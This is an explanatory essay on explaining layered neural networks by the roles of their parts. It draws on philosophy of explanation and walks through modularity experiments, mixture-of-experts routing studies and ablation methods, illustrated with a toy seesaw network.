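# Explaining a layered neural network by the roles of its parts

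## What it means to explain a network by its parts

A componential explanation accounts for what a system can do by the roles and organisation of its parts. In a washing machine, for example, a valve lets in water, an element heats it, a motor turns the drum and a pump empties it. Anyone who knows these roles and their order understands how the machine cleans clothes. The philosopher Andy Clark named this strategy in *Being There* (1997). He thought it also applies to artificial neural networks, or at least to those with several layers.

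An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Engineers choose its layout, and a training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the network gives more correct answers on a set of examples. The trained network may read handwriting or continue a text. The designer of a washing machine decides what the pump is for before it is built, but people have to work out what a trained network's parts are, and whether they have separate jobs at all, after training.

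### A network small enough to read

Suppose a seesaw has two pegs on each side of its pivot, one metre and two metres out. Someone hangs a load on each peg, and a network has to report how far the seesaw is from balance. Each load exerts a turning force equal to its weight times its distance from the pivot, and the seesaw balances when the turning forces on the two sides are equal. The loads, from left to right, are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.

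The smallest element of a network is the unit, which holds one number, its activation. A unit multiplies the activation of each unit before it by a weight (a fixed number for the connection between them) and adds up the products. In a very common design, it then replaces any negative total with zero. Units that work in parallel on the same incoming numbers form a layer. The activations of a layer between input and output make up a hidden state, called "hidden" because it appears in neither the data nor the answer.

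The seesaw network has two hidden layers of two units each, and a single output unit:

- first layer: *L* = 2*a* + *b*, and *R* = *c* + 2*d*
- second layer: *P* = max(0, *L* − *R*), and *Q* = max(0, *R* − *L*)
- output: *y* = *P* + *Q*

With loads of 1, 3, 2 and 2, the first layer gives *L* = 5 and *R* = 6, the second gives *P* = 0 and *Q* = 1, and the output is 1. The network is easy to explain componentially. The first layer calculates the turning force on each side, the second calculates how much either side exceeds the other, and the output unit passes on whichever excess is above zero.

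Now consider a twin with exactly the same layout. Its first layer does the comparing straight from the loads: one unit has the weights 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the other has the same weights with the signs reversed. Its second layer merely copies the first. The twin gives the same answer as the original for every possible set of loads, and yet no unit in it holds the turning force on the left. The explanation in the last paragraph is true of the original and false of the twin. Componential explanations make claims about the inside of a system, and no amount of agreement between outputs and right answers can settle them. (The weights here come from pencil and paper. Training could in principle arrive at either version, or at some mixture that is much harder to describe.)

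A component here is any part of a network that an explanation treats as one unit: a layer, a block of layers or a subnet. A subnet is a subset of the network's units or weights. In the original seesaw network, the unit *L* and the weights that feed it form a subnet for the left side. A designer may build in a subnet deliberately, or an investigator may find one after training. All signals pass through a layer, but a subnet can span several layers and carry only some of the signals.

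Most large networks also have residual connections, which the seesaw network lacks. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so later layers receive the sum of all earlier contributions. If the second layer above had one, it would pass on (5, 6) + (0, 1) = (5, 7) instead of (0, 1). The output unit would then produce 12 with its present weights, so training would have to find different ones. Residual connections also change how we describe a layer's role, because the layer now changes a running total. The next layer receives the 7 with no indication that 6 was already there and this layer added 1.

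The transformer, the design behind current language models, makes heavy use of this device. It works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a separate hidden state, often thousands of numbers long, for each position in the sequence. It consists mainly of a stack of blocks, and each block has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between positions. For each position it scores how relevant the other positions are (in most language models, only the earlier ones and the position itself), turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and brings in information from those positions in those proportions. The feed-forward part works on every position separately and is itself a small network, not unlike the one for the seesaw. Leaving out a rescaling step, a typical block does this to the hidden states *x*:

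- *x*′ = *x* + attention(*x*)
- *x*″ = *x*′ + feed-forward(*x*′)

If the four loads were given as a sequence of tokens, an attention part would have to bring them together at one position before a feed-forward part could compare the two sides. The layout of a transformer alone therefore suggests a rough division of labour, though training may not produce it.

### Clark's three styles of explanation

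Clark describes componential explanation alongside two other styles of explanation. He treats all three as independent of how a system is built, so a network does not belong to any of them merely because it is a network.

Interactive explanation, which he nicknames "catch and toss", gives the surroundings a larger role. On this view, the brain receives an input from the world and responds with an action, which changes the world so that the next input is easier to deal with. For example, a cook who lays out the ingredients in the order of use can look at the worktop instead of having to remember what comes next. The real thinking still happens inside the brain, on this view, and can still be explained part by part.

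Emergent explanation is even less like explaining a washing machine by its parts. A traffic jam can travel backwards along a motorway while every car in it drives forwards. No driver has the job of moving the jam, and a list of what each driver does would explain its movement poorly. It is better to track a quantity that belongs to the whole pattern, such as the density of traffic along the road. Clark expected componential explanation to work less well for systems like this, where the parts influence one another so thoroughly that none has much of a role of its own.

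Clark gave two reasons for not using the older word "reduction" for explanation by parts. First, philosophers of science had mostly taken reduction to be a relation between theories, understood as bodies of laws stated in sentences. One reduces a theory of heat, for example, by deriving its laws from those of mechanics. Explanations in biology and artificial intelligence seldom take that form. They are usually partial models that account for a larger capacity, such as a television set's capacity to receive pictures, by specifying some components and how they interact. Second, readers who see "emergent" contrasted with "reductive" tend to suppose that the facts about an emergent whole's parts leave it unexplained. Clark regarded emergent explanations as accounts of how wholes arise from lower-level facts, and so as reductive in a loose sense. They differ from componential explanations in how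 the parts combine.

The contrast between laws and parts is still a standard way to sort explanations in cognitive science. Zednik (2011) reports that philosophers usually take connectionist explanations, which appeal to neural networks, to describe mechanisms. He reports that they usually take dynamical explanations, which describe mathematically how a system changes over time, to explain events by showing that they fall under laws. Clark's claim about networks belongs with the mechanistic explanations.

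Clark has in mind highly structured networks with many layers, such as one that reads handwritten zip codes, and networks made up of smaller networks. He writes that we can better understand how such a network succeeds by asking what roles its "gross components" play, meaning its layers or subnets. He adds that this kind of explanation is "most compelling" when the components have a straightforward representational interpretation, that is, when we can readily take them to represent things in the task and to operate on those representations.

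Clark says that explanations by parts are "most compelling when" the parts have a representational reading, which is weaker than saying "only when". This leaves room for less compelling explanations that only describe what the layers do. His own example shows that a part can have a clear role without representing anything, since the pump in a washing machine stands for nothing. The stronger claim, that parts of a network have explanatory roles only if they represent something, would need an argument that this passage does not contain. Clark does explain why roles and representation tend to go together. In intelligent systems, the distinctive roles of components are usually defined by reference to the form or content of the representations they process. "Usually" allows for exceptions, and "form or content" seems to allow roles that could be specified from the shape of an internal state, without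 knowing what the state is about.

The first half of the claim is also modest, since we can advance our understanding of a system without completing it. An account of three layers out of twelve might be enough to do that.

### Beer's two conditions

Clark explains what a straightforward representational interpretation would be by quoting Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist known for building and analysing small simulated agents. Beer requires the system to have reliably identifiable internal configurations that one can usefully interpret as representing aspects of the domain. It must also have reliably identifiable components that one can usefully interpret as transforming those representations algorithmically, by steps that someone could write down as a procedure.

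The wording is hard to trace further back than Clark. He cites page 225 of a work listed in his bibliography as *Computational and dynamical languages for autonomous agents* (1995), but Beer's chapter of that name runs from page 121 to page 147. Another 1995 paper by Beer, *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, ends at page 215. The reference must contain an error, so it is safest to credit the two conditions to Beer as quoted by Clark.

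The original seesaw network meets both conditions. The pair (*L*, *R*) is a configuration that stands for the turning forces on the two sides whatever the loads are, which is presumably what "reliably" demands. The second layer subtracts one force from the other, which is a step in the obvious procedure for finding an imbalance. The twin does not entirely fail the first condition, because it has states that stand for the size and direction of the imbalance. But its second layer only copies, and nothing in the network turns a representation of two separate forces into a representation of their difference. The two conditions therefore need separate evidence, since a network can have internal states that represent something about the task but few components that transform them.

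The word "usefully" is the weak point. It seems to make the matter depend partly on how much an observer gains from the interpretation. That fits a claim about when explanations are more or less compelling, but it leaves open how useful an interpretation has to be before anyone should believe it.

### Homunculi and functional analysis

The idea behind the two conditions is older than multi-layer networks. In *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (1994), Wheeler describes the principles of homuncular decomposition in classical artificial intelligence, the tradition that built programs out of symbols and explicit rules. On these principles, a system divides into a hierarchy of specialised sub-systems. Each sub-system solves a sub-task by performing computations on representations, and the sub-systems communicate their results by passing representations to one another. Wheeler stresses that the homunculi,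 or little men, are strictly metaphorical. He says that, without the metaphor, the principles still hold that a system really has internal structures that an outside observer can usefully interpret as information-bearing states, and internal modules that the observer can usefully interpret as manipulating, sending and receiving those states. Beer's conditions, as Clark quotes them, are very close to these commitments.

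Wheeler's example is Shakey, an early mobile robot. A perception module built a symbolic description of the surroundings. A central system, with sub-modules for problems such as reasoning and planning, used that description to produce a second one, of the desired actions, and the action mechanisms responded to it. Explaining Shakey by its parts therefore takes little more than reading its design documents. But Shakey succeeded in a simplified environment of sparse, static blocks, whose faces were painted different colours so that its vision program could find the edges.

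Clark credits Wheeler with the observation that connectionist work is also open to a kind of componential explanation, though Wheeler was critical of the approach. Wheeler allows that the framework of representations and computations may suit the models that connectionists usually study, but he suspects that the match is merely convenient. He argues that networks need a different sort of explanation when they control a complete agent in a changing world and have internal dynamics comparable to those of biological networks. He also describes robots that already do without homunculi. One of them, Herbert, roamed the halls of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collecting empty soda cans. Each of its fourteen "layers" connected sensing to action for one kind of behaviour, unlike the layers of a network, and they affected one another only by suppression or inhibition. Wheeler says that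 the principles of homuncularity do not apply to such designs. Saying what each layer is for still explains a good deal about a robot like Herbert, which suggests that componential explanation is the broader notion and homuncular decomposition a special case of it.

Daniel Dennett argues in *Brainstorms* (1978) that clever parts can explain a clever system if each part is stupider than the system it helps to explain. The standard objection is that a homunculus, a little man who understands the messages inside the head, needs an explanation just as much as the whole person does. Dennett replies that the regress is harmless because a committee of stupider homunculi does the work of each one, and so on down, until the remaining jobs are so simple that a machine can do them.

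Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) gave the same kind of explanation a more exact form, without homunculi. It explains a system's capacity by analysing it into other capacities, of the system or of its parts, that together amount to the first when exercised in an organised way. For example, an assembly line can build a product because each worker can do one small task and the workers do their tasks in the right order. A part's function, for Cummins, is whichever of its capacities the analysis appeals to. He holds that an analysis explains more when the component capacities are simpler than the one being explained and different in kind from it, and when the explanation depends more on how they are organised.

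Neural networks are unusual in this scheme because Dennett's bottom level is there from the start. Each unit multiplies, adds and discards negative totals, which requires no intelligence. The difficulty is finding parts at a level between the units, which are too simple to tell us much, and the whole network, whose capacity needs explaining. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence), Rabiza (2026) notes that single neurons do straightforward arithmetic, but that viewing them in isolation doesn't show how they contribute to the network's behaviour, so researchers look for other components. Candidates include layers; filters, which respond to a small pattern wherever it occurs in an image; and circuits, which are groups of connected units that turn some features of the input into others.

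Rabiza draws on the "new mechanists", philosophers of science who think that to explain a phenomenon is to show how organised parts and their activities produce it. He takes two strategies from them: decomposition, which breaks a system into parts or operations, and localisation, which assigns the operations to the parts. Localisation requires that something in the system perform each operation, and the seesaw network and its twin differ on this point. "Find the turning force on each side, then compare" is a sound analysis of the capacity to judge balance in both networks, but only the seesaw network contains something that performs the first step.

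### Causal roles and representational roles

The description of the unit *L* so far has mixed two kinds of role. Its causal role is what it does to other states and to the output, described without mentioning seesaws. *L* doubles the first input, adds the second, and then pushes *P* up and *Q* down. Its representational role is what it does, described in terms of what its inputs and outputs stand for in the task domain. In this sense, *L* calculates the turning force on the left.

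The same fourteen weights could also compute the winning margin in a basketball game without three-pointers, where a field goal is worth two points and a free throw one. The four inputs would be the home team's field goals, the home team's free throws, the visitors' free throws and the visitors' field goals, and *L* would hold the home team's score. Every causal role in the network would stay the same, but every representational role would change. The weight of 2, which reflected the outer peg being twice as far from the pivot, would now reflect a field goal being worth twice as much as a free throw. The internal state that does the representing is called the vehicle and what it represents is called the content, so the same vehicle has different contents in the two tasks.

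What the parts of a network do partly constrains what they can represent. Shea, a philosopher who works on mental representation, considers two neurons whose firing rates add together in a third. He points out that this transformation is suited to calculating the sum of the quantities that the first two neurons represent. If a system uses it to perform addition, the transition between vehicles is faithful to their contents. If the seesaw network is instead given a temperature and a house number in place of the two left-hand loads, *L* will still double one and add the other, but the result will not be a useful quantity. A representational role therefore requires both a suitable causal role and a connection to a domain in which that causal role is the right one.

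Accounts of real networks often switch between describing the network's operations and describing what its layers represent. Rabiza first describes an image classifier in terms of filters that slide across the input, a step that eliminates negative values, and a pooling step that merges the outputs of clusters of neurons into one. A few lines later, Rabiza describes the layers as representing edges, lines and curves, and higher layers as representing more abstract shapes. The statements about operations follow from the network's layout and would also be true of a network with random weights. An account of what a particular layer has learned to do must therefore draw on the trained weights, whichever kind of description it uses. If it mentions edges and curves, it must also be right about the pictures.

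## Choosing what to explain and which parts to use

An investigator has to specify which success to explain, on which inputs, and compared with what, because "Why does this network work?" is too vague a question to identify any parts.

With loads of 1, 3, 2 and 2, the seesaw network outputs an imbalance of 1. To explain why it outputs 1 and not 0, we can compare it with a network that doesn't account for distance. That network would add up the loads on each side, get 4 and 4, and output 0. Its second layer could be the same as the original's, so the explanation lies in the first layer, in the weights of 2 on the outer pegs. To explain why the output is 1 and not −1, we can compare the original with a network that subtracts *R* from *L* and so outputs −1. Its first layer could be the same as the original's, so the explanation lies in the later layers, which turn an excess on either side into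 a positive number.

The range of inputs matters just as much. If the right-hand pegs are always empty, *R* and *Q* stay at zero and the output is *L*. Someone who tested only loads like these could delete *R* and *Q*, see no change, and conclude that the network has no parts for comparing the two sides.

Philosophers of science have long held that the search for a mechanism begins with a careful description of the phenomenon. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) urge researchers who look inside neural networks to begin the same way. They want studies to go beyond benchmark scores and map unexpected behaviour in edge cases and patterns of breakdown, because different algorithms fail differently. They also reject the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. They argue that the best choice of parts depends on whether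 the aim is to control outputs, to understand how a network handles new cases, or to detect deception.

That seems right about the choice between coarse and fine parts, but it doesn't make every choice acceptable. The description "one unit for each side's turning force" is false of the twin network, whatever the investigator's aims.

### Parts from the blueprint and parts found after training

The easiest parts to use are those in the network's design: layers, blocks and, in some language models, "experts", which are alternative subnets within a layer. Everyone agrees where these parts begin and end, and an experimenter can remove one cleanly. But engineers choose the boundaries largely for ease of training and speed on the available chips, so one job may be spread across several parts, or one part may do bits of several jobs. The design therefore provides only what Rabiza calls a structural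 decomposition, which divides a system by the physical properties of its parts, and not a functional decomposition, which divides it by what the parts contribute.

The alternative is to look for parts after training, such as a cluster of units or a selection of weights. Rabiza's example is a group of units that no one designed, which detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. Researchers at OpenAI worked out how it operated and then built the algorithm they had inferred into a new network from scratch, a demanding test of whether they had understood the part. Other researchers use sparse features or components of the weights as their parts, instead of units or groups of weights.

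### What makes a partition a good one

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, gave the classic account of when a system divides well in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined a building insulated from the outside, with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and over a long period the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures. Simon called systems with these two properties nearly decomposable.

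A network that passes signals once from input to output has no short and long run to compare, so researchers usually use the strength of connections instead of time. A good partition has strong connections inside each part and weak ones between parts. The second property also has a counterpart, as in the seesaw network, where the second layer receives only the summary 2*a* + *b*, not *a* and *b* separately.

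We can measure this in the seesaw networks by ignoring the signs of the weights and grouping each first-layer unit with one side's loads. None of the first layer's weight crosses between the sides in the original, but half of it does in the twin, however we group the units. Even the original can't be divided this way at every layer, because *L* and *R* both feed *P* and *Q*. A partition that works well at one layer can therefore be useless at the next.

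Strong connections do not guarantee that parts have separate jobs. A large weight has no effect if the unit feeding it always outputs zero on the inputs being studied. So a good partition also needs evidence from interventions. Disturbing one part should damage the capacity assigned to it and leave the other capacities intact. The damage should also be more selective than when randomly chosen parts of the same size are disturbed, because removing any large enough part will damage some capacity.

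William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), treat decomposition and localisation as heuristics, meaning working assumptions that make a search manageable but may turn out false. Researchers start by assuming that a system is nearly decomposable. They often attribute a whole capacity to one part at first and later divide it among several. On this view, the way a localisation fails can suggest how the parts interact.

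### Shapes and places

For decades, researchers have used a small artificial task from 1989 to test when dividing a network helps. In primates, one pathway in the brain identifies objects and another processes where they are. Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are "What" and "Where" Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, asked whether this division has computational advantages. Their networks received 81 images on a "retina" of 5 × 5 cells, each showing one of nine shapes in one of nine positions. Each shape consisted of five lit cells inside a 3 × 3 frame. Nine output units represented the shape ("what") and nine represented the position ("where").

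The network had 25 inputs, 18 hidden units and 18 outputs. In the undivided version, every hidden unit fed all the outputs, for a total of 774 connections. In the divided versions, each hidden unit fed either the "what" outputs or the "where" outputs, for a total of 612. The most successful version had 14 hidden units for "what" and 4 for "where", and it clearly outperformed the undivided network despite having fewer connections. But Rueckl and colleagues found that splitting helped only when both streams had enough resources. O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues (1990), in *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties*, summarise this condition as splitting the hidden units "in the right proportion".

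The usual explanation for the benefit is that it comes from avoiding interference. Training nudges each weight up or down to reduce the error. If a weight affects both answers, reducing the "what" error may require increasing the weight while reducing the "where" error requires decreasing it. This conflict cannot arise when a weight affects only one answer.

The allocation is lopsided because "what" is harder than "where". "Where" is linearly separable, so one layer of weights can solve it without hidden units. Suppose that every shape touches all four sides of its frame. Give the output unit for each position a weight of 1 from each of the nine cells in that position's frame and 0 from the rest. A shape in that position scores 5. A shape anywhere else has at least one lit cell outside the frame, so it scores at most 4, and a threshold between 4 and 5 gives the right answer. "What" needs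 hidden units that respond to combinations of cells, because whether a cell is evidence for a particular shape depends on where the shape is. The central cell of the retina, for example, belongs to all nine frames, and it is a corner of one, the middle of another and the edge of a third.

Rueckl and colleagues set the allocations by hand. *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks* (Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi, 2000) used simulated evolution instead. Each of 18 genes determined whether one hidden unit connected to the "what" outputs, the "where" outputs or both, and the networks with the lowest error reproduced. In one set of simulations, the weights also evolved. In the other, each network inherited only its layout and learned its weights by backpropagation, the standard method of calculating which way to adjust each weight. The table gives averages over ten runs, with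 errors summed over all 81 images.

| Simulation by Di Ferdinando and colleagues | Units for "where" | Units for "what" | Units for both | Error on "where" | Error on "what" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and weights both evolve | 10.1 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 33.6 |
| Layout evolves, weights learned | 4.7 | 12.2 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

Evolution came close to the split of 14 and 4 on its own when the weights were learned, but it usually produced the opposite split when the weights evolved too. Di Ferdinando and colleagues suggest that the networks that reproduced early on had mastered the easy "where" task and tended to have most of their units on it, and that later mutations could not move the units back.

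That can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the ten runs "what" did get more units and the error on it stayed above 25. A sensible division of units does not ensure good performance. Both sets of simulations also produced mostly divided layouts, so the presence of separate parts is little evidence of how well they suit the task.

### Experts that compete

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto (1991) let the division arise during learning. *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, by Jacobs and Jordan, describes a later version of their design, in which three expert networks with 36, 18 and no hidden units compete for the same "what" and "where" tasks. The experts receive the image and a signal that indicates which task to perform. A fourth network, the gate, receives only the task signal and gives each expert a share *g*, and these shares add up to one. The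 final output is the average of the experts' outputs, weighted by their shares.

The competition comes from the training rule. After each example, an expert's responsibility for it is proportional to

*g* × exp(−*d*² / 2*σ*²)

where *d* is the distance between the expert's output and the right answer, and *σ* sets how sharply the rule punishes distance. Suppose two experts have equal shares, *σ* is 1, and their squared distances are 1 and 3. Their responsibilities come out at about 73% and 27%. Each expert then corrects its error in proportion to its responsibility, and the gate moves its shares towards the same figures. The better expert therefore learns more from the example and is more likely to win the next one like it.

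In these simulations, the expert without hidden units always learned the "where" task and one of the larger experts learned the "what" task. Competition separated the tasks and matched each to a network with a suitable structure.

The result is less spontaneous than it looks, because the gate receives only the task signal. If the experts divided the work at all, they had to divide it by task rather than by shape or region of the retina. A second experiment by Jacobs and Jordan constrained the division less. Six experts learned to drive a simulated robot arm carrying various payloads, and the gate received each payload's identity but not its mass. Different experts came to handle light, medium and heavy payloads, although nobody had supplied that grouping.

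John Bullinaria, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, raised a broader doubt about this line of work in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* (2001). He repeated the evolutionary test on the original 81 images. With 18 hidden units and the sum of squared errors, the measure Rueckl and colleagues had used, a population that began undivided evolved close to their best split. He then switched to cross-entropy, another standard measure, which corrects confidently wrong outputs more strongly. The population evolved a completely undivided layout and learned better than the divided one. With 36 hidden units, the results of the squared-error runs became erratic and sometimes depended only on the random starting numbers.

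The task was the same throughout, so we cannot predict separate parts from interference alone. Bullinaria notes in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems* that a capable learning algorithm may cope with conflicting corrections by itself. He adds that gated experts are hard to set up without a built-in bias towards division, and that when he removed this bias, the two error measures again gave different results.

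Johnston and Fusi (2026) report in *When and why modular representations emerge* that specialised groups of units emerge to support complex behaviour, such as responding to the same thing differently in different contexts, only when the input is low-dimensional (described by a few independent quantities). They also describe an implicit modularity, in which the whole population of units carries separate signals along perpendicular directions. Sorting the units into groups would not reveal this division.

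### Searching ordinary networks for subnets

None of this shows how well a large network divides into parts when it wasn't trained to do so. Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper and colleagues measured this from the weights alone in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). They treated the units as points joined by lines, with thicker lines for larger weights, and used a standard algorithm to divide the points into clusters. For each cluster, they calculated the weight of the lines leaving it as a fraction of all the weight attached to its units, then added up the fractions. A low total means that the network divides well.

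Trained networks typically divided into clusters better than networks with random starting weights, and often better than copies of themselves with the weights shuffled. The comparison with shuffled copies matters more because training changes the sizes of weights, and a few very large weights can make even a random network look clustered.

Clusters found this way might not have any particular function. In *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Shlomi Hod, Casper, Filan and colleagues tested whether the units in a cluster are important to performance as a group and respond to similar features of the input. They found clusters that met both conditions, even when they used only the weights to form them. This supports treating some clusters as components, but it doesn't show what each one does.

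In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber instead started with a function and searched for the weights that perform it. They froze the weights of a trained network and trained a mask, a set of on-off switches with one for each weight, to keep as few weights as possible while the network still performed a chosen subtask well. Comparing the masks for two subtasks shows how much of the network the subtasks share.

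If a network has reusable parts, it should use the same part whenever it needs the same function. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers and found that the networks largely used different weights for the two additions. More generally, they found that networks tend to use different weights for different functions but fail to reuse weights for the same function. A componential explanation of the adding network would need two parts with the same role, so it would be longer than the washing-machine picture suggests, but it could still be true.

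Michael Lepori, Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick combined masks with removal in *Break It Down* (2023). Some of their tasks required a network to find the odd one out among several images by combining two simpler rules, such as whether one shape lies inside another and whether shapes touch. They searched for a subnet that followed one rule, then checked whether deleting it hurt the network's performance on that rule but not on the other. It often did, in both vision and language models. They use the term structural compositionality for when a network breaks a task into subtasks and solves them in separable subnets.

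The deletion test provides most of the evidence here, because training a mask is itself a powerful form of learning. Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues showed in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020) that a large network with random, untrained weights contains subnets that classify photographs about as well as a smaller trained network. A mask that isolates a good adder may therefore have created the adder by leaving out other parts of the network. The evidence for a subnet is much stronger if the intact network loses exactly the ability that the mask picked out when the subnet is removed.

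### What experts in language models divide

Many recent language models contain experts that descend from Jacobs and Jordan's design. In a mixture-of-experts transformer, each feed-forward part consists of many parallel experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The name "expert" suggests that each one specializes in a subject, such as chemistry or law.

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) examined whether the experts in the language model Mixtral divide their work by topic, and found no obvious pattern. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Papers in physics, biology and philosophy went to much the same experts. The regularities that did appear seemed closer to syntax. For example, the word "self" in Python code and the spaces that indent the code tended to go to the same experts.

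Not all later models behave this way. In *OLMoE* (first released in 2024), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues describe a model with 64 smaller experts per layer, eight of which handle each token. They found that its experts clearly specialise by domain, such as scientific papers or computer code, and by vocabulary. They suggest that Mixtral may lack this because its developers started from an ordinary trained model and copied its feed-forward parts to make the experts.

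A token's identity could explain much of this sorting, since scientific papers and programs contain different words. Matthew Olson and colleagues controlled for this in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) by using pairs of sentences that share a word. The chosen experts overlapped more when the word had the same meaning in both sentences, so routing in large models responds to meaning as well as to the word itself.

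A network's experts may divide only part of their work by subject. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Yan Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined groups of experts in three models on questions from many academic subjects. A small "standing committee" received most of the routing weight regardless of subject. A qualitative analysis linked the committee to syntax and the structure of reasoning, and the less used experts to knowledge of particular fields.

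The choice of layer also matters. Lucas Bandarkar and colleagues report in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) that early and late layers route tokens differently depending on the language, while middle layers route translations of the same text similarly. When they steered the middle layers towards experts that English versions of a task often used, performance in other languages rose slightly. This is some of the better evidence that routing patterns reflect roles, because it comes from an intervention. Most of the other findings are about which tokens reach an expert, and two experts that receive different tokens might still process them in the same way.

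Training choices explain some of the disagreement. Developers usually penalise uneven use of the experts so that all of them get used. *Demons in the Detail* (Zihan Qiu and colleagues, 2025) points out that common training software applies this penalty to a few passages of text at a time. The model must then spread the tokens in a passage of computer code over all the experts, which makes any of them less likely to specialise in code. When Qiu and colleagues measured the balance over a much larger batch, experts specialised more by domain and the models performed better. As in Bullinaria's simulations, a technical detail of training strongly affected whether the parts divided the work.

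The evidence does not show that experts generally specialize by subject or by syntax. An investigator can treat an expert as a candidate component, but has to establish its role separately for each model and layer.

### Designing networks to have localised parts

If training does not reliably produce parts with clear jobs, designers can try to force it to. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) argue that networks are hard to interpret because they are so densely connected, which they attribute partly to hardware that moves information easily. They propose machines with less communication between nodes and more capable computation inside each node. They argue by analogy with simpler models that work well on small datasets, and do not present a trained system that shows the benefit.

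Localisation can limit what a model is able to do. A neural additive model gives each input its own small network and adds up the results, so anyone can see what each input contributed. In one comparison, such a model could not do the seesaw task. Whether an extra kilogram on the left raises or lowers the imbalance depends on which side is already heavier, and none of the small networks receives information about both sides.

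Less drastic methods penalise or remove connections during training. Seet and colleagues cite brain-inspired modular training, which assigns the units positions in an imaginary space and penalises longer connections more heavily. On small tasks, its developers reported more modular and interpretable networks with only slightly worse performance. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI went further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), training language models in which almost all weights are zero. For several simple hand-made tasks, they could isolate small circuits whose units often corresponded to natural concepts. Greater sparsity made the models less capable for their size, and the researchers had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by current standards.

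In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Alex Cloud and colleagues instead choose a region of the network in advance and label some of the training data. Labelled examples adjust only the weights in that region. Related examples without the label tend to use the same region, so the labelling can be incomplete. Igor Shilov and colleagues used a version of the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) to confine knowledge of biology to one set of weights in a small language model, so that they could delete that knowledge after training.

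In that model, the designers know before training where the knowledge of biology should be, much as an engineer knows which part of a washing machine is the pump. But they have chosen only the part's subject matter and location. They still have to find out after training how the weights there turn a question about cells into an answer.

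## Finding causal roles by removing, skipping and reordering parts

Researchers can look for a component's causal role in a neural network by removing or changing it and seeing what happens, much as someone could learn what a washing machine's pump does by disconnecting it and finding the clothes sitting in water after a wash. Experiments on a network can be more precise, because researchers can repeat a run with exactly the same input, change a single number and restore everything afterwards. They don't need to know what the component represents to do this.

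### Ablation and its variants

Ablation means removing a component or replacing its output with an uninformative value. Researchers commonly use three kinds of replacement, and the seesaw network shows how much the choice can matter. With loads of 1, 3, 2 and 2, it calculates *L* = 5 and *R* = 6 and outputs 1. Suppose we ablate *L*:

- Zero ablation sets *L* to 0, and the output becomes 6. This tells us what the network does when the component contributes nothing. In the seesaw network, 0 happens to be a sensible value, since it means that the left side is empty. In a larger network, a unit may always sit near 40, and a 0 there is something that later layers never received in training. The damage may then come from the strangeness of the value.
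- Mean ablation sets *L* to its average over many inputs. If that is 6, the output becomes 0. Here the question is what the network loses when later layers get a typical value that carries no information about this particular input. The average can still be a strange value. If a unit is 0 for half of the inputs and 10 for the rest, its average of 5 never occurs.
- Resampled ablation gives *L* the value it has on another input, chosen at random. Each value is then realistic, and the experiment tests whether the output depends on the component matching the current input. If the other input makes *L* equal to 7, the output is 1, the same as before. A single draw can hide a component's importance by luck, so experimenters average over many.

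The outputs are 6, 0 and 1 for the same component and the same loads, so a report that "ablating *L* changed the output by 5" means little unless it includes the ablation method.

Other procedures work on whole layers. A layer with a residual connection turns a state *x* into *x* + *f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the layer's contribution.

- Skipping the layer passes *x* on unchanged, which is the same as zero ablation of everything the layer would have added. It tests whether the rest of the network needs that contribution.
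- Swapping two neighbouring layers tests whether either depends on the other's work. If one layer adds 3 and the next adds 4, a starting value of 1 becomes 8 in either order. If one adds 3 and the next doubles the total, 1 becomes 8 in the original order and 5 in the other.
- Repeating a layer in place of its neighbours tests whether they all do the same thing.
- Resetting a layer returns its weights to the random values they had before training, while the other layers keep their trained weights. It tests whether the network needed to train that layer, which is a different matter from whether it needs the layer at all.

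In the last procedure, the experimenter records the network's states on a clean input, then runs the network on a corrupted version that spoils the answer. In a third run, the experimenter uses the corrupted input again but restores one state to its clean value, and measures how much of the original answer returns. For example, changing both left-hand loads to 4 makes *L* equal to 12 and the output 6. Restoring *L* to 5 brings the output back to 1.

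Ablation tests whether the network needs a state, and restoration tests whether that state is enough to bring the answer back. Restoring *R* in this example has no effect because the corruption never changed it. The output depends on *R* as much as on *L*, but restoration can only reveal the effects of states that differ between the two inputs.

### When separate losses do not add up

Suppose components *A* and *B* both estimate the same quantity, and the network outputs whichever estimate is larger. On one input, *A*'s estimate is 10 and *B*'s is 9.

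| Components set to zero | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| *A* | 9 | 1 |
| *B* | 10 | 0 |
| *A* and *B* | 0 | 10 |

The losses from removing each of the two components separately add up to 1, but removing both together causes a loss of 10. Someone who removed only one component at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters much.

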